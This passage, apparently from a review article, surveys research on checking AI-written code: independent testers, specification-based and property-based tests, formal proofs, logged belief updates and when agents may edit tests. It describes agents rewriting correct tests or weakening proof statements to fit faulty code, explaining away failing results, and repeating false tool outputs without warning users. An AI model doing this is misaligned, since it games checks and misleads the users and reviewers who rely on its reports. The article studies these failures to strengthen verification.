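The last column estimates how often three attempts at the same task would all succeed. Each task was run five times, and its score is the share of possible groups of three runs in which every run was correct. The score is 1 if all five runs were correct, 0.4 if four were, 0.1 if three were and 0 if fewer were. With Astra as the coder, 15 tasks had five correct runs, one had three and one had one, so the average score is (15 + 0.1 + 0)/17 ≈ 0.888.

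The testers approved 16 wrong programs across the two pairings, 15 of them on two tasks in which the coder must write the interpolation functions for an unusual triangular plate element. On one of these tasks, Astra and Fable had each scored 100% when Hamdi and colleagues measured how well they write tests, but as testers they approved a wrong program in eight of ten runs. So a test can reject a fixed set of faulty programs and still accept the mistake a coder actually makes.

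### What else changed besides independence

The rise to 88.8% can't all be attributed to independent testing. The models working alone gave a single response and couldn't run code. Each pair could run code, exchange feedback and go through up to 50 versions, using up to two million tokens per run. Neither Astra nor Fable worked alone as an agent under those conditions.

The effect of being able to run and revise code in SimpleAgent varied among the other models in the study. Claude Opus 5 rose from 65.9% to 77.1% on the same measure, while GPT-5.6 Luna slipped from 38.8% to 38.2%. A gain as large as Claude Opus 5's would account for more than half of Astra's 20 points.

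The pairs also combined knowledge from two different models, but this didn't always help. On the plate-bending task without helper functions, Astra was right in three of five single responses and Fable in none, and each pair scored the same as its coder had scored alone.

Hamdi and colleagues call for a comparison with single agents on the same compute budget. Another useful experiment would use one model in both roles and let the tester read the source code in half of the runs. If the score fell in those runs, the loss of independence would be the cause.

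The test-writing experiments by Konstantinou and colleagues come closer to isolating the effect of independence, because they varied only whether the model saw the faulty program. On one of the problem sets, the researchers made the task descriptions vague or incomplete. Tests written from these poor descriptions still detected 10.6 to 14.0 percentage points more faults than tests written with the code in view. Hiding the code therefore seems worthwhile even when the description is poor, although in the main experiment, tests written without the code still missed three-quarters of the faults.

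### Tests written from a list of rules

A tester that can't see the code depends on the description it works from. Haeri and Ghelichi (2026), in *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code*, measured how much a better description helps. They wrote short requests for small functions and left out some of the required behaviour. For example, they requested a function that restricts a number to a range, but didn't specify what should happen if the lower limit is above the upper one.

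Two Claude models wrote programs from these requests. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then wrote tests without seeing the programs, either from the same request or from a complete list of rules with one test per rule. The models repaired their programs after failures, and a hidden set of tests decided whether the final versions were right. Of the 48 original programs, 30 were faulty:

| Tests | Faulty programs detected | Final programs correct |
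|---|---|---|
| None | | 38% |
| From the request | 0 of 30 | 38% |
| From the request, twice as many | 3 of 30 | 42% |
| From the request, with advice to test edge cases | 18 of 30 | 60% |
| From the list of rules | 30 of 30 | 100% |

The content of the rules mattered far more than their format. Tests written from the same rules, presented as a single paragraph, detected 27 of the faulty programs. When the tester had to work out its own list of behaviours from the request, its tests detected only 2.

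However, only the tester had the rules. The coder couldn't be expected to know unstated requirements, so much of the gain comes from information the failing tests supplied. The main comparisons left out the obvious alternative of giving the coder the rules directly. On eight tasks with fully specified algorithms, the models made no mistakes in 45 valid programs, so the tests had nothing to catch. The experiment is good evidence about missing requirements but little evidence about requirements that a model misreads.

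It also describes a tester that worked without the rules on a function that converts a positive whole number into the letters of a spreadsheet column. In all three attempts, the tester tried the number 0 and expected an error, although the reference program returns an empty text. Across three tasks of this kind, tests written without the rules wrongly rejected correct code in 33% of checks, compared with 0% for tests based on the rules. Guessed expectations can also damage the code. In another task, the tester expected a duration of one hour to appear as "1h 0m 0s" instead of "1h", and the repairs moved the program toward the wrong format.

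Haeri and Ghelichi damaged some of the lists on purpose. Removing the rules about invalid input cut detection from 30 of 30 to 6. Adding a rule that described the buggy behavior as correct left detection at 30, because the correct rule still produced its own test, but 15 of 87 tests had wrong expected results. Even a correct rule doesn't guarantee a useful test. For the rule that a group size must be at least 1, the tester tried 0, which the program already rejected, and so missed that it accepted −1. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) likewise finds that expected results taken from a written specification improve fault detection but still need checking.

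### Rules that hold for every input

A tester can avoid working out the expected result for each input by testing a general rule. In property-based testing, the tester writes a rule that should always hold and a generator that produces many random inputs, and a program searches for an input that breaks the rule. Astra's test of moving the whole boundary used such a rule, but for a single case. *Agentic Property-Based Testing* (2025) lists some common rules, for instance that decoding an encoded text returns the original, or that applying certain functions twice has the same effect as applying them once.

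*PBT-Bench* (Jing, Wang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the method with a sorting function that loses repeated numbers. Given 3, 1, 3, it returns 1, 3. The result is in order, so a rule that only requires order would miss the bug. A second rule, that each number must appear as many times in the output as in the input, exposes it on any list with a repeat.

Some rules are too weak to expose a fault, so choosing one takes thought. A leap-year function, for example, should give the same answer for any year and the year 400 years later. The faulty function that checks only for divisibility by four always obeys this rule, so no number of random inputs would expose it. It fails the rule that any 400 consecutive years contain exactly 97 leap years, because it counts 100.

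Jing and colleagues planted 365 bugs in real Python libraries and had agents look for them with property-based tests derived from the documentation. Eight models found between 42.1% and 83.4% of the bugs. Claude Opus 4.8, tested later, found 81.2% this way but only 39.3% when told just to write a test that fails, usually because it stopped after exposing one bug. The property-based instructions also told it to cover the whole documentation, so the improvement may not have come from the type of test.

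The two kinds of test tended to miss bugs for different reasons. In a sample of failures with ordinary tests, 59% had a wrong expected result. With property-based tests, the usual problem was the generator, which produces the test inputs. In 31% of the sampled failures, the agent had filtered out exactly the inputs that trigger the bug, and in another 31% it had chosen too narrow a range of values. Testing general rules therefore makes wrong expectations less of a problem, but choosing inputs is still difficult. Prompts to seek counterexamples might help with that, though the evidence for them comes mainly from number games.

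Agents also invent general rules when they write tests. In Haeri and Ghelichi's experiments, property-based tests written from the incomplete requests detected 28 of the 30 faulty programs, but 2 of 15 test sets rejected the reference program because they required an error for the Roman numeral IIII, which the specification allows.

### What a proof can settle

A formal proof covers every input, whereas tests on random inputs can miss a bug. The author states in a precise language what the program should do, then proves that it does so. A proof checker such as Lean verifies each step by fixed rules, so the result doesn't depend on how confident the author is or whether the same model wrote the program and the proof.

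The checker can't determine whether the statement matches what the user wanted. For the earlier "at most n" function, the correct statement and the misread one differ by a single symbol:

correct: count(L, n) = number of positions i with L[i] ≤ n

misread: count(L, n) = number of positions i with L[i] < n

A model that misreads the task can write the wrong program, state the second line as its specification, and prove that the program meets it. The proof is valid, but the function returns 2 instead of 4 for the list 3, 5, 7, 7, 9 and n = 7. Ghanem argues that formal checks restore independence for the kinds of fault they cover, but that none of them catches an error in the specification. Ghanem therefore concludes that people must keep authority over the specification.

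An agent can also weaken the statement to be proved until the program satisfies it. The faulty leap-year function is provably correct for the years 1901 to 2099, because the only century year in that range is 2000, which is a leap year. If the agent adds that range as an assumption, it has changed the theorem to fit the faulty code, just as test accommodation changes a test. A reviewer should therefore read the statement and its assumptions even if the checker has accepted the proof.

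A few worked examples from the user are an easy way to test a statement. If the user confirms that the answer for the list above is 4, the misread version fails immediately. A statement can also be too strict. *SpecGuardBench* (2026) notes that most benchmarks don't detect this because they compare specifications with only one correct program. A specification that merely describes that program may reject other correct ones.

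### Recording what a result changed

Better tests don't help if the agent disregards their results. *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (Takahara and Mizoguchi, 2026) introduces a harness, the Hypothesis Evolution Protocol, that makes the response to evidence a separate, recorded step.

When the agent proposes a hypothesis, it has to state a probability that the hypothesis is true. It can change this number only by attaching evidence and giving a reason. The harness lets it declare the hypothesis supported at 0.8 or above and refuted at 0.2 or below. Between those values, the agent has to keep testing or shelve the hypothesis and explain why. Every entry stays in a log that the agent can't overwrite.

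Applied to the failed test from the first section, the protocol would block both easy ways out. The failure lowered the probability that the code is right from 0.8 to 0.36, which is too low to submit the code and too high to discard it. Suppose the agent then runs a second test of the same quality whose errors have nothing to do with those of the first:

P(right | second test fails) = (0.36 × 0.1) / (0.36 × 0.1 + 0.64 × 0.7) ≈ 0.07

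P(right | second test passes) = (0.36 × 0.9) / (0.36 × 0.9 + 0.64 × 0.3) ≈ 0.63

A second failure settles the matter against the code. After a pass, the agent still has to find out why the first test failed.

Takahara and Mizoguchi compared their agent with one that makes and revises plans, using GPT-5.5 for both. Both had to find out which crystal structures a simulation model favors and why. Over three runs, the planning agent spent 83% of its classified steps on tests and none on belief updates. The setup partly explains this difference, since Takahara and Mizoguchi's agent had a tool for recording updates and instructions to use it. The planning agent may well have revised its beliefs without stating a probability. The comparison also didn't measure which agent's conclusions were more accurate, so the demonstrated benefit is that a reader can trace how the agent reached a conclusion.

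Two details suggest that the protocol would not stop an agent determined to rationalise its answer. The agent decides whether to certify a computed result as trustworthy, and an uncertified result doesn't change the hypothesis's probability. An agent could explain away a failed test by declining to certify it, although the log would show this. Also, although beliefs moved in both directions, every hypothesis that started above 0.7 ended up supported. The agent may have been confident only when it had good reason to be, or it may not have tested those hypotheses hard enough. The second possibility matters for coding agents because they usually start out confident in their code. Takahara and Mizoguchi suggest automatic checks or a separate auditor for the evidence.

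### When the result itself is wrong

Requiring agents to accept every result would stop them from dismissing good ones, but it could also lead them to accept false ones. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) show this risk in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*. They gave 14 models 300 arithmetic problems and a tool that runs code, then secretly replaced the numbers in the tool's output with false ones. In the more plausible version, they changed the size of the number by a factor of up to two and also reversed its sign half of the time.

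The models gave the false number as their final answer in 35.5% of cases. On problems they could solve without the tool, the rate was still 33.5%. The rate ranged from 4.9% for Muse Glimmer 30B to 60.4% for GPT-5.4 nano. These are mostly smaller models. The researchers tested four stronger models only with corrupted web searches, and those models accepted about half of the false answers.

Two Qwen models mentioned a conflict in 88% and 96% of the runs in which they adopted a false number from the code tool, and in most of those runs their reasoning also contained the right number. Across the code and search experiments, only 4.2% of the final answers that repeated false content included a warning to the user. As in explaining away, the model resolves a contradiction without finding out which side is wrong, but here it gives up the correct answer.

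A model's own tests are much more likely to give wrong results than a real Python interpreter, which rarely returns false numbers. Taherkhani and colleagues cite a finding that invalid tests often make up 34% to 62% of the unit tests that models write. An agent that changed its code every time one of its tests failed would break a lot of working code.

In six of the models, an instruction to verify conflicting results with further tool calls reduced the adoption of false numbers from the code tool from 40.2% to 30.4%. When the tool returned correct numbers, accuracy stayed at almost 100%. Confidence thresholds for tool results, which helped in mathematics, address the same problem. With both methods, a contradiction leads to more checking instead of automatic acceptance of one result.

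### When an agent may change a test

Agents need some freedom to correct their tests, since freezing the tests lowered success in the experiments by Yu and colleagues. But Haeri and Ghelichi warn that a loop that repairs code and tests together can rewrite a correct test to match faulty code.

*TestSuiteBench* uses a procedure that other checks could copy. When a test fails on a program known to be correct, a judge has to decide whether the test or the specification is at fault. To blame the test, the judge must quote the sentence in the specification that was misread when the test was written, or one that states the program's actual behaviour. The verdict doesn't count unless the quotation matches the specification word for word. If no sentence covers the behaviour, the judge normally has to treat the specification as incomplete.

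A coding agent has no program known to be correct, but it can follow a similar rule. It may change what a test requires only if it can quote a passage from the task that contradicts the old expectation, and it must work out the new expectation from that passage, not from the program's output. Suppose the task states that years divisible by four are leap years, except century years that aren't divisible by 400:

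| The test expects | The code returns | What the task settles | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 is an ordinary year | Leap year | 2000 is divisible by 400, so the test is wrong | Change the test |
| 1900 is an ordinary year | Leap year | 1900 is not divisible by 400, so the test is right | Change the code |
| An error for the text "soon" | Ordinary year | Nothing about invalid input | Ask the user, or state the assumption |

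Deleting a test, skipping it or loosening its condition should also count as a change. The agent doesn't need to quote anything for repairs that don't alter the input or the expected result, such as installing a missing package, but it should rerun the test afterwards.

For each change, the harness should keep the old test, the new one and the quoted passage, and run both tests on the final program. The agent's closing message should list these changes next to the claim that the tests pass. Because of self-attribution bias, it would be sensible to have a fresh session approve the changes, and to show it the task and the two tests but not the code.

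No experiment here has tested this rule as a whole, and quoting a phrase doesn't guarantee that the agent understands it. An agent that misunderstands "at most 7" can quote the phrase accurately and still expect a count of 2. But the user would see the phrase, the list and the number 2 side by side, and could spot the mistake without reading any code.
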